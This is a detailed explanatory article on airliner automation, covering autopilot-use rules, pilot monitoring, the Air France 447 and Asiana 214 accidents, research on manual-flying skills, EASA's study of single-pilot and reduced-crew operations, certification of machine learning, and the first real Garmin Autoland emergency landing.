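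The requirement to use the autopilot above 29,000 feet matters much more. If an aircraft takes 20 minutes to climb to that height and spends the last 25 minutes of the flight below it, an 11-hour flight is above 29,000 feet for 615 of its 660 minutes. The rule alone then requires the autopilot for about 93 per cent of the flight. For a 72-minute flight, the figure is 27 minutes, or 38 per cent. On short flights, therefore, most of the time on autopilot comes from other rules and from the choices of airlines and pilots. Only 168 of the 3,778 pilots who answered IATA's question on recent manual flying said they had flown by hand in high-altitude cruise.

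Satellite-based routes encourage the use of automation in the climb and descent. Area navigation (RNAV) lets an aircraft fly any chosen path, regardless of where ground beacons are. Required navigation performance (RNP) adds monitoring and alerts so that aircraft can follow more precise paths. According to the Inspector General's audit, the FAA requires a working flight management system to approve an airline for the more efficient departures and arrivals, but lets the airline decide how pilots use the automation. Between 2010 and 2013, seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of RNAV arrivals.

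Even where pilots are allowed to fly these routes by hand, they often have reasons not to. Many respondents told IATA that complex routes, dense traffic and strict noise rules near airports made manual flying too much work. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) notes that some procedures require the autopilot because they must be flown so precisely.

More than 100 ILS approach procedures in the United States forbid crews to let the autopilot follow the radio beams below a certain height, or at all, according to MITRE's *Instrument Landing System (ILS) Autopilot Coupled Approaches* (2024). A faulty signal could make the autopilot pitch the aircraft up or down suddenly. MITRE, a US research organisation, used airline recorder data to check whether crews complied at six runways where the ban covers the whole ILS approach. It counted only flights that still had the autopilot on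 below 5,000 feet. About 24 per cent of these disconnected it between 1,000 and 600 feet, and another 17 per cent did so below 600 feet. The results are preliminary and do not cover all US flights. They measure the height at which crews disconnected the autopilot, not the total time it was on, but they show that some crews leave it on where the rules require them to fly by hand.

### Airline policies on manual flying

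Airlines can set stricter limits than the regulators. Two of the nine airlines in the Inspector General's audit discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Policies also differ between regions. In IATA's survey, 57 per cent of pilots based in Europe said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limitations, compared with 13 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa. Across all regions, 1,238 pilots said their airline wanted the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off and off as late as possible on the approach, and about half of them were based in the Middle East and North Africa. These figures count pilots, not airlines, so a few large airlines could account for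 much of the difference.

European airlines' policies on automation vary widely, according to EASA. Some require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

A written policy may also differ from what pilots feel free to do. Some pilots told IATA that their manuals appeared to encourage manual flying but that managers punished deviations found in the recorder data. Fear of punishment also came up in a more recent survey of training managers and chief pilots, described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). The survey covered only 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers) and asked about policies and training, not minutes flown by hand. All the European airlines surveyed said their pilots practised manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary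 flights.

Regulators have encouraged more manual flying because they worry that pilots lose skills they don't practise. In 2017, the FAA recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical, according to *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025). The FAA also drew up a survey of 324 respondents on how airlines and other operators had responded. EASA is more cautious about manual flying with passengers on board. In 2025, it noted that FAA guidance from 2022 suggests extensive manual flight may be possible in normal operations, and said that airlines should first assess carefully when pilots may practise. It wants airlines to consider the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience, and to keep the practice out of high-altitude airspace with reduced separation.

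EASA's recommendations are not binding. Current rules do not specifically require pilots to practise manual flying outside their annual proficiency checks, according to Leonidov. Between those checks, airlines and pilots largely decide how much to fly by hand.

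## What pilots do while the automation flies, and how well they take over

The two pilots have plenty to do even when the autopilot flies nine-tenths of a trip. Airlines divide the work between a pilot flying, who directs the aircraft through the autopilot or by hand, and a pilot monitoring, who checks the flight path, the systems and the other pilot. The pilot monitoring usually talks to controllers and reads the checklists too. The pilots commonly swap roles between flights, but the captain keeps final authority.

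Much of the pilots' work is checking the computers' output. When the flight management system calculates where to begin the descent, the crew should check the result with an informal calculation, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, so an aircraft at 35,000 feet should start down about 105 miles from an airport at sea level. If the computer gives 60 miles, someone has probably made an error entering the data.

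The crew also compare the fuel in the tanks with the amount the flight plan predicted for each stage. A steady shortfall of 300 kilograms may only reflect a long taxi before take-off, but a growing one could be caused by a headwind or a leak, and the crew may have to land early. The pilots also decide how wide a detour to request around bad weather. The radar in the nose shows rain ahead but detects high-altitude ice crystals poorly.

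When equipment fails, the aircraft's alerting system may list the steps to take. The crew still have to decide which pilot flies and which works through the list, and whether to continue or divert. The nearest airport may have a short runway or bad weather, and a better one may be an hour farther away.

Near the ground, the main decision is whether to abandon the approach. Airlines set a height, often 1,000 or 500 feet above the airport, by which the aircraft must be on the right path at the right speed with suitable thrust. If it isn't, the crew should go around, which means adding thrust, climbing away and trying again.

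### Monitoring

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, notes that automated systems can create new risks. It argues that automation brings benefits only if designers support the people who use and maintain it. For pilots, a major risk is poor monitoring.

The NTSB found monitoring errors in 31 (84 per cent) of the 37 airline accidents it reviewed in 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The review covered only major accidents in which the crew had played a part. A later example is UPS Flight 1354, a cargo aircraft that crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, in August 2013. Neither pilot had kept track of the altitude.

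Monitoring is hard to test because an attentive pilot can look much like an inattentive one. FAA inspectors told the Inspector General's auditors that they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for call-outs, the short announcements pilots make when they act or notice a change. Experts suggested testing whether pilots detect a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path. Of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed, only five specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. A 2013 FAA rule required airlines to include monitoring in their procedures and in some simulator sessions, but did not require them to grade it.

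### Mode confusion, dependency and loss of skill

Three problems often blamed on "too much automation" have different remedies. One is mode confusion, in which the crew think the automation is following one rule when it is following another. On early Airbus A320s, for example, the same window on the control panel showed either an angle or a rate of descent. A pilot who wanted a gentle slope of 3.3 degrees could command a descent of 3,300 feet a minute if the wrong mode was active. Clearer displays and better teaching of the modes can reduce such errors.

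Automation dependency is a habit of relying on the automation when doing something else would be better. A dependent pilot may be able to fly by hand, yet keep reprogramming the computer while the aircraft drifts off its path. Airline policy can encourage or discourage this habit. A pilot who has lost manual skill, by contrast, takes over but flies badly, and the remedy is practice.

One event can involve all three problems or none of them. The Lion Air crew's trouble with MCAS fits none of them well, because nobody had told the pilots it existed.

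An ICAO panel's *Automation Study Report* (November 2023) reviewed 77 accidents and 309 major incidents, and found signs of dependency on automation in 28 of the accidents (36 per cent) and 47 of the incidents (15 per cent). The panel also found that dependency is under-reported. This is plausible, because a flight recorder shows when a pilot disconnected the autopilot but not why the pilot waited, and investigators can easily leave out a habit they did not look for.

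The panel's percentages are shares of accidents and incidents, so they don't show how often dependent pilots fly without trouble. Pilots on uneventful flights might be just as dependent. An accident rate, by contrast, divides accidents by flights. For 2023, ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024) counted 66 accidents in 35.25 million departures, or 1.87 per million. The panel's percentages would also change with the choice of events, since a set chosen for its automation problems would give higher shares than a random one. The gap between 36 and 15 per cent may exist because dependency turns incidents into accidents, or because investigators study accidents more thoroughly and so find more signs of it.

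Leonidov compiled a similar count for loss of control in flight, in which an aircraft leaves its intended path because the crew lose control of its attitude, speed or height. Of 73 such accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024, 41 involved deficient manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or improper control inputs. A pilot who flies very well by hand can still recognise a problem late, so the 41 cases are not a count of lost manual skill.

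### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. According to the BEA's final report (2012), the captain left for a rest break at about 02:02 UTC, while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, and two co-pilots took over.

At 02:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrottle. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers had received conflicting speeds. The fly-by-wire system switched to simpler rules that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling. One co-pilot said he had the controls.

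The aircraft was still flying normally at that moment. If the pilot had held the same pitch and thrust, its speed would have barely changed, and the airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, he pulled the nose up while correcting a roll to the right. The aircraft began to climb, at up to nearly 7,000 feet a minute, and lost speed. At 02:10:16, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds, but neither started the procedure.

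At 02:10:51, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling back, although recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then fell. By then, about a minute after the disconnection, the airspeed displays were working again.

The captain returned at about 02:11:42. The aircraft had dropped back through 35,000 feet and was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds because the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was very low. When the pilot later eased the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The recording ended at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected,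 and everyone on board died.

The BEA concluded that the crew never identified the stall. It also found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. "Loss of skill" therefore describes this accident poorly, since it implies that they had once learned to do this. They also lost their speed readings and protections at the same moment as the autopilot, so the aircraft was harder to fly than it had been a second earlier.

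### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013 in clear weather. The radio beam that marks the approach slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent visually. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and the pilot monitoring was on his first trip as an instructor. They lost track of the aircraft's speed, according to the NTSB's accident report (2014).

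The aircraft was too high about five miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which climbs or descends to the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet there in case they had to abandon the approach. Because the aircraft was below that altitude, the automation started a climb and added thrust.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot at about 1,600 feet, some 80 seconds before the crash, and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, overriding the levers put the autothrottle into a state labelled "HOLD", in which it stayed switched on but left the levers where the pilot had put them and no longer controlled the speed. The main displays showed the new label, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

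At 500 feet, about 35 seconds before impact, the speed had fallen to the correct 137 knots, and it kept falling because the engines were at idle. The aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the correct rate of about 700. The airline's rules required a go-around at this point. At 200 feet, about 16 seconds before impact, the speed was down to roughly 118 knots. The crew realised they were low and slow, but did not begin a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time. It hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

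According to the Inspector General's summary, the NTSB found that the crew misunderstood the automation, let the speed drop through poor monitoring and failed to go around properly. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would protect the speed, as it does in most other modes. The NTSB also blamed the system's complexity and the inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The crew switched off the flight directors but never had both off at the same moment, which would have changed the autothrottle to a mode that held the approach speed.

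Mode confusion explains why the thrust stayed at idle, but the airspeed was displayed throughout, and a pilot who checked it could have pushed the levers forward without understanding the mode. Asiana's policy may have weakened the habit of checking airspeed. The NTSB noted that the airline emphasised full use of the automation and did not encourage manual flying on ordinary flights.

### Experiments on pilots' skills

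Researchers began studying how pilots forget skills long before the modern cockpit. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots retained well-learned hand-eye skills, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

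Airline pilots fly constantly but leave much of the work to machines, so Casner and colleagues tested whether the same pattern applied to them. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, through arrivals, approaches and missed approaches in a simulator. The pilots flew first with the autopilot on, then by hand, initially with the flight director and autothrottle and later with only the basic instruments. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what kind of thing they were thinking about.

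| Measure | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director and autothrottle | By hand, from basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival speeds missed by more than 10 knots | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival altitudes missed by more than 300 feet | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Missed-approach speeds missed by more than 10 knots | Not tested | 12 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Thoughts unrelated to the flight | 20.0% | 11.7% | 6.9% |

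Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had kept their hand-flying skills reasonably well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. The differences during the arrival were not statistically significant. During the missed approach, pilots unexpectedly kept to their speed less well with more automation, and that difference was statistically significant. Because similar errors had occurred during the arrival, the researchers suspected that pilots have trouble with the autothrottle when the autopilot is off. Asiana 214 had crashed in that configuration the year before they published.

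Cognitive tasks caused more trouble. When the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management system, which none of them practised, 15 of the 16 could still tune a beacon and reach it. But they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors that large suggest they had overlooked an instruction, since clumsy flying would more likely put them a few hundred feet off. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. Pilots had significant problems recognising the faults. Those whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks.

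The experiment had 16 volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't show how good these pilots once were or what caused the weaknesses. The 2010 study by the Flight Safety Foundation found worse hand flying. Its 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed all of them below the standard for a US airline licence, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill. On a five-point scale where 4 met the standard, average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, according to the Inspector General. Holding patterns may have scored lowest because flying them without a computer takes a lot of mental work.

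*Flying the Needles* provides stronger evidence that practice affects hand flying, because it studied 126 randomly selected pilots. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 747 results. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter operationally, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured the average distance from the ideal path, so a pilot could become less precise without deviating far enough to be counted in the 747 study.

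The FAA has since paid for a study of pilots who had stopped flying altogether. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues compared three groups of eight pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. One group was current, another had last flown the aircraft type 6 to 12 months earlier, and the third 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of the 24 pilots flew an Airbus A320 and half a Boeing 737. The study focused on how they managed the flight path rather than how steadily they steered.

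Knowledge of how the flight management system, autopilot and autothrottle work and interact appeared to fade more than other knowledge. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed more vulnerable than planning or communicating, and the group away longest did the first three slightly less often. Lubold and colleagues also found that time away did not explain all of the decline. Each group contained different people, and eight pilots are too few to rule out that some were better to begin with. Still, the results suggest that understanding the automation is a skill that needs practice, so more hand flying alone would not prevent another case of mode confusion.

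None of these experiments gives a reliable rate of forgetting. Leonidov uses a formula in which skill falls exponentially without practice:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the starting skill, t is the time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov uses a 30 per cent decline in cognitive skills over four months, which makes λ about 0.09 a month. Leonidov sets the minimum acceptable skill at 80 per cent of the starting level, which a pilot would reach after two and a half months without practice. But Leonidov credits the 30 per cent figure to Casner and colleagues, who tested active pilots only once. They could not have measured a decline over four months, so any training interval based on this figure is a guess.

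In the 2025 survey of training managers and chief pilots, which Sunjoo Advani of International Development of Technology presented, 30 per cent admitted that they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. The survey was small, so that is only about seven airlines. Halldale reports that separate data from one large non-European operator showed 25 to 30 per cent of its pilots using significant rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though their landings were not necessarily bad. Advani also described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level in the most basic fly-by-wire mode, where the computers give the least help.

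### Automation's effect on safety

Defenders of cockpit automation reply that flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines adopted it. The Inspector General criticizes the FAA's oversight but says better design, training and use of automated systems contributed to the US safety record. Investigators examine the flights on which a takeover failed, but judging automation also requires knowing how often an autopilot kept a tired crew out of trouble, and nobody counts those flights.

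Automation is more precise at routine flying. In the 747 experiment, the same pilots in the same simulator missed fewer speeds and altitudes during the arrival with the autopilot on, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. The autopilot also freed some of the pilots' attention for monitoring, but they spent part of it thinking about other things. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a companion study by the same team found that pilots' minds wandered during uneventful periods that designers had meant them to use for planning ahead.

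It is much harder to say how many accidents automation has prevented. Airlines got better autopilots at about the same time as more reliable engines, ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance systems and better simulators, so the long fall in accidents can't be credited to any one of them. Short-term changes in the accident rate don't isolate automation's effect either. The global rate rose from 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to Aviation Today's *ICAO Warns of Rising Air Safety Risks*. A change in cockpit automation is unlikely to have caused that 37 per cent increase, because automation changes far too slowly to have such an effect in one year.

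A better test would compare similar aircraft at airlines with different policies on manual flying. But only one of the 66 accidents in 2023 was fatal, so such a study would have very few crashes to compare. It would have to use less serious events, such as unstable approaches or speed deviations, and assume that they predict accidents.

Simulator experiments can show that pilots fly less precisely or think less clearly without a particular aid, because researchers can switch it off and hold the rest constant. Accident investigations can show that a misunderstanding of the automation contributed to a particular crash. This evidence supports keeping the automation and training pilots better for when it stops helping, but it doesn't support the claim that airliners would be safer with less automation overall.

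### Guidance on practising manual flying

Since January 2013, the FAA has urged airlines to promote manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. According to Halldale's summary, its current advisory circular recommends that airlines focus on manual flight training, give pilots more opportunities to fly manually and the freedom to use them, and avoid overly prescriptive automation policies. EASA's June 2025 bulletin puts more weight on assessing the risks first.

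According to Leonidov, airlines have also had to give pilots upset prevention and recovery training since 2019, which teaches them to avoid and recover from stalls and extreme attitudes. Advani considers this only a partial solution, because weak everyday flying is one reason crews get into upsets.

Simulators are a limited substitute for real flights. Advani argues that they are forgiving and lack real weather, busy radio traffic, fatigue and much of the surprise. Crews can practise the lessons of Asiana 214 fairly easily on an ordinary flight by disconnecting the autopilot and autothrottle on a clear day with little traffic and watching the speed themselves. The lessons of Air France 447 are harder to practise in flight because airlines must use the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where the thin air makes an aircraft handle differently. Pilots therefore have to learn to fly by hand at cruising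 height almost entirely in a simulator.

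## Attempts to fly airliners with one pilot or none

Airliners carry at least two pilots even though the autopilot does most of the flying. Manufacturers have proposed using more automation to let one pilot rest for hours at a time, and some researchers have studied leaving one or both pilots on the ground. These proposals differ mainly in who could take over if something went wrong.

Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would put only one pilot on a large airliner for the whole flight. In remote piloting, the cockpit is empty but a pilot on the ground directs the aircraft over a data link. With no pilot on board or on the ground, software flies the aircraft and makes the decisions, within goals and limits that people have set.

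EU rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial jet, and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA. One of them may already nap for up to 45 minutes during cruise. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rests, for two to two and a half hours at a time, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

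### What would have to replace the second pilot

A second pilot checks the first pilot's work, notices if the first pilot becomes unfit to fly, shares the work when equipment fails, and helps decide where to land. A computer can do some of the checking when engineers can predict the error. It could compare the altitude set on the control panel with the one a controller sent by text message. Judging whether to pass north or south of a storm is much harder to program. A pilot flying alone would have to check such decisions without help, and may well misread the situation the same way the second time.

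Pilots can become incapacitated suddenly, from a heart attack for example, or gradually, through illness, fatigue or lack of oxygen. In a 1971 simulation cited by Rutten and colleagues, fellow crew members took a minute and a half on average to notice subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes.

In a survey described in Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (2025), pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot flying 800 hours a year would notice it once or twice a year. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary fatigue, so this is not a rate of medical emergencies.

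US accident data from the 1980s include 32 cases of pilots becoming incapacitated on charter and similar flights, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same period, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because accident records could easily miss a lone charter pilot who fell ill but still landed.

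If the crew smell smoke but don't know its source, they may have to isolate parts of the electrical or air-conditioning system and see whether the smoke clears, perhaps while wearing masks and goggles. A lone pilot would have to do this while also flying, talking to controllers and choosing an airport with a long enough runway and suitable weather.

During eMCO, automation would need to fill these gaps only until the resting pilot was fully awake and back at the controls. SiPO is far more demanding because there is no other pilot to wake. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would need to detect the pilot's incapacitation, almost instantly when near the ground, then complete or abort the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. In engineering terms, SiPO is therefore closer to a pilotless airliner than to eMCO, because an airliner that could do all this could practically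 fly itself, leaving the pilot mainly to decide how to handle unforeseen events.

Pilots on the ground could do some of the work. Giving each flight its own ground pilot would save no labour and make communication within the crew harder. One ground pilot could instead watch several flights and help when needed, but might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded. Both arrangements would need a secure and reliable link to the aircraft. Airlines could also train a flight attendant as a backup pilot, but would have to keep that person's flying skills up to date.

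### The EASA study

EASA commissioned a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots, and a smaller review of the risks of SiPO. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR led the work and delivered its final risk report in June 2025. Its researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They listed what two pilots do in situations from a routine radio call to an engine failure, then worked out what would change if one pilot were resting. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) reports that they also consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and associations of pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers.

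The first experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. During the eMCO period, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots flying alone felt bored and rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Automation that makes the job easy enough for one pilot may therefore make it harder for that pilot to stay alert.

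Crews also had to handle an engine fire after cutting an eMCO period short, and they performed no differently from crews in a comparison flight without the interrupted rest. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so neither pilot had to handle it alone. The experiment was also small, so it could have missed a real difference. Crews said it was hard to work as a team again after the interruption.

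Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. EASA's guidance on cockpit naps allows 20 minutes for recovery, but in the experiments most participants struggled to keep to a fixed recovery period. Several said one would not work in practice, and many thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to wait while a colleague dealt with a problem. People are also poor judges of their own sleep inertia, so a captain may feel ready to take over too soon.

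The second experiment used an A350 simulator to test normal flight and emergencies. In a scenario where a passenger fell ill, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. A second pilot is there to catch this kind of mistake, though one case doesn't establish an error rate. In this scenario, pilots who ended the eMCO period early had a lower workload than those who waited. During a complex system failure, workload was sometimes high but varied a lot between crews.

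If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, people without extra oxygen could typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible.

They also found no instrument that could detect incapacitation as well as a colleague can. Cameras can measure blinking and eyelid closure, but may be unreliable in some lighting or when a pilot wears sunglasses. A device could prompt the pilot to respond at intervals, as in some trains, but it could interrupt other tasks or raise false alarms. Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the crew would find out after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as fellow pilots took in the 1971 simulation. Cargo flights have no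 cabin crew to make these checks.

Under eMCO, the lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between toilet breaks.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, eMCO's safety equivalence to two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Nobody measured an accident rate, so the study did not show that eMCO would cause more crashes. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the researchers also could not judge whether those systems would work. But the burden of proof was on those who wanted to change the two-pilot rule, so the lack of evidence was enough to hold eMCO back.

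### The dispute over eMCO

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA between 2019 and 2022 to approve eMCO for large aircraft, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that its new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better during cruise. Airlines carry extra pilots on very long flights so that the crew can take turns resting, and eMCO could reduce how many they need. Supporters propose it only for some airliners. AviTrader names the Airbus A350 and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X as suitable because they exceed the minimum safety standards for certification.

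The savings would also depend on limits on pilots' working hours. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from eMCO unless regulators relaxed these limits, and they found no sign that regulators planned to do so. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training. Pilots would have more opportunities to sleep, but the researchers could not determine whether pilots would be less tired overall.

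Pilots' unions oppose flying with one person at the controls. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, said the study showed that its safety concerns were "real, substantiated, and now supported by science", according to Aviation Line's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but these interests don't make either side's arguments wrong. The study supports the unions' concerns about today's cockpits but doesn't rule out a future cockpit that could replace the second pilot. IFALPA also said that this was "not a final verdict".

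In January 2025, before the study was finished, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, EASA made eMCO part of its work on a "smart cockpit" instead of starting to write rules for eMCO (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). This cockpit would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and protect against security threats.

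EASA wants airlines to use this technology with two pilots first, and will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show a safety benefit. That would let airlines find out how often an alertness monitor misses a drowsy pilot while a second pilot is still in the cockpit. None of the 12 rulemaking tasks added in the 2026 edition of EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* would reduce airline crews.

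### Airbus's research on automatic take-off and landing

Airbus has been developing some of the technology that a smaller crew would need. In June 2018, it began the Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project to guide aircraft on and near the runway using cameras and image recognition, without the radio beams that conventional autoland needs. Airbus announced its first fully automatic vision-based take-off in January 2020 and the end of the project that June.

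The DragonFly project followed in November 2020. It covered automatic flight in emergencies and help for pilots while taxiing, and tried to make the technology work in bad weather and at airports without special equipment. Optimate, which began in 2023, put an A350 cockpit on a road vehicle to test automation on the ground. It includes collision protection and a virtual assistant that interprets controllers' instructions. Airbus plans to finish the project with an automated gate-to-gate trip in an A350 test aircraft.

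In June 2026, Airbus showed its Vision Landing Application at a technology fair in Paris. The software analyses images of the runway from cameras on the aircraft and estimates the aircraft's position. The basic geometry is simple. When a runway is far away, its distance is approximately:

distance = runway width ÷ angle the width fills in the image

with the angle in radians. A runway 45 metres wide that fills 0.015 radians, or about 0.86 degrees, is 3,000 metres away. If the software places the runway's edges slightly too far apart and makes the angle 2 per cent too large, it will put the aircraft about 60 metres too close. It therefore has to find the edges accurately, even in rain or glare.

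These projects are demonstrations, and none has given airlines a certified system for landing by camera. Airbus described the landing application as "far from commercial certification", and Mobility Engineering's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) repeated that description two months later. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that projects such as DragonFly may stay at the research stage for years because regulators have shown little support for smaller crews.

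### Certifying machine learning

Airliners must meet a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't show this by testing alone. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need to test it for about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying day and night would take about 3,400 years to fly that many hours.

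Regulators therefore also examine how engineers develop the software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers write down what the program must do, link each requirement to the code and show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

This works poorly for a neural network, the kind of learned model commonly used to recognise images. Nobody can write a complete description of how runways look in every light and weather, so developers train the network on examples. Its code consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, and processing a few images may be enough to run all of it. But the network's behaviour depends on a huge number of values set during training, so testing every line of code doesn't show whether the network will recognise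 a wet runway at dusk.

Engineers can reduce the risk by limiting what depends on the learned component. Conventional software could compare the camera's estimate of the aircraft's position with one from radio beams or satellites, and reject the camera's estimate if the two disagree. This would be useful at a well-equipped airport, where the camera would be an extra check. It would help less at a remote airstrip with no radio beams or usable satellite signal, one of the places where Airbus hopes the cameras will be most useful.

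EASA began a rulemaking task on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence in June 2024, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to its 2026 safety plan, it intends in 2027 to adopt a general specification and guidance on how to comply. It also plans to adapt the rules for particular areas of aviation, with consultations in 2026 and 2028.

The task builds on earlier EASA guidance for systems that assist people (Level 1 on the agency's scale) or work jointly with them (Level 2). An airliner with no pilot would probably be Level 3.

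### The first emergency landing by Garmin Autoland

Some smaller aircraft can already land themselves in an emergency. Garmin, an avionics company, developed its Autoland system for cases where the pilot can no longer fly. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically. It chooses an airport based on factors such as runway length, wind and rain. It then flies there, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Garmin began test flights in 2014 and first obtained certification in 2020.

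Garmin's Autoland system had its first real use on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a small twin-engine turboprop, was flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the aircraft's emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically.

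Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and broadcast by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious. They left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why cabin pressure had failed. The operator said the pilots were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. Controllers cleared the aircraft to use any runway, and it landed safely. The FAA opened an investigation, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*.

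Garmin designed Autoland mainly for passengers without a working pilot, and the FAA-approved flight manual limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. While Autoland was on, the pilots could apparently talk to controllers only on the emergency frequency. Autoland also cannot abandon an approach and go around. The pilots were supervising the system, but according to The Air Current, the manual does not explain such limitations to a pilot who is monitoring it.

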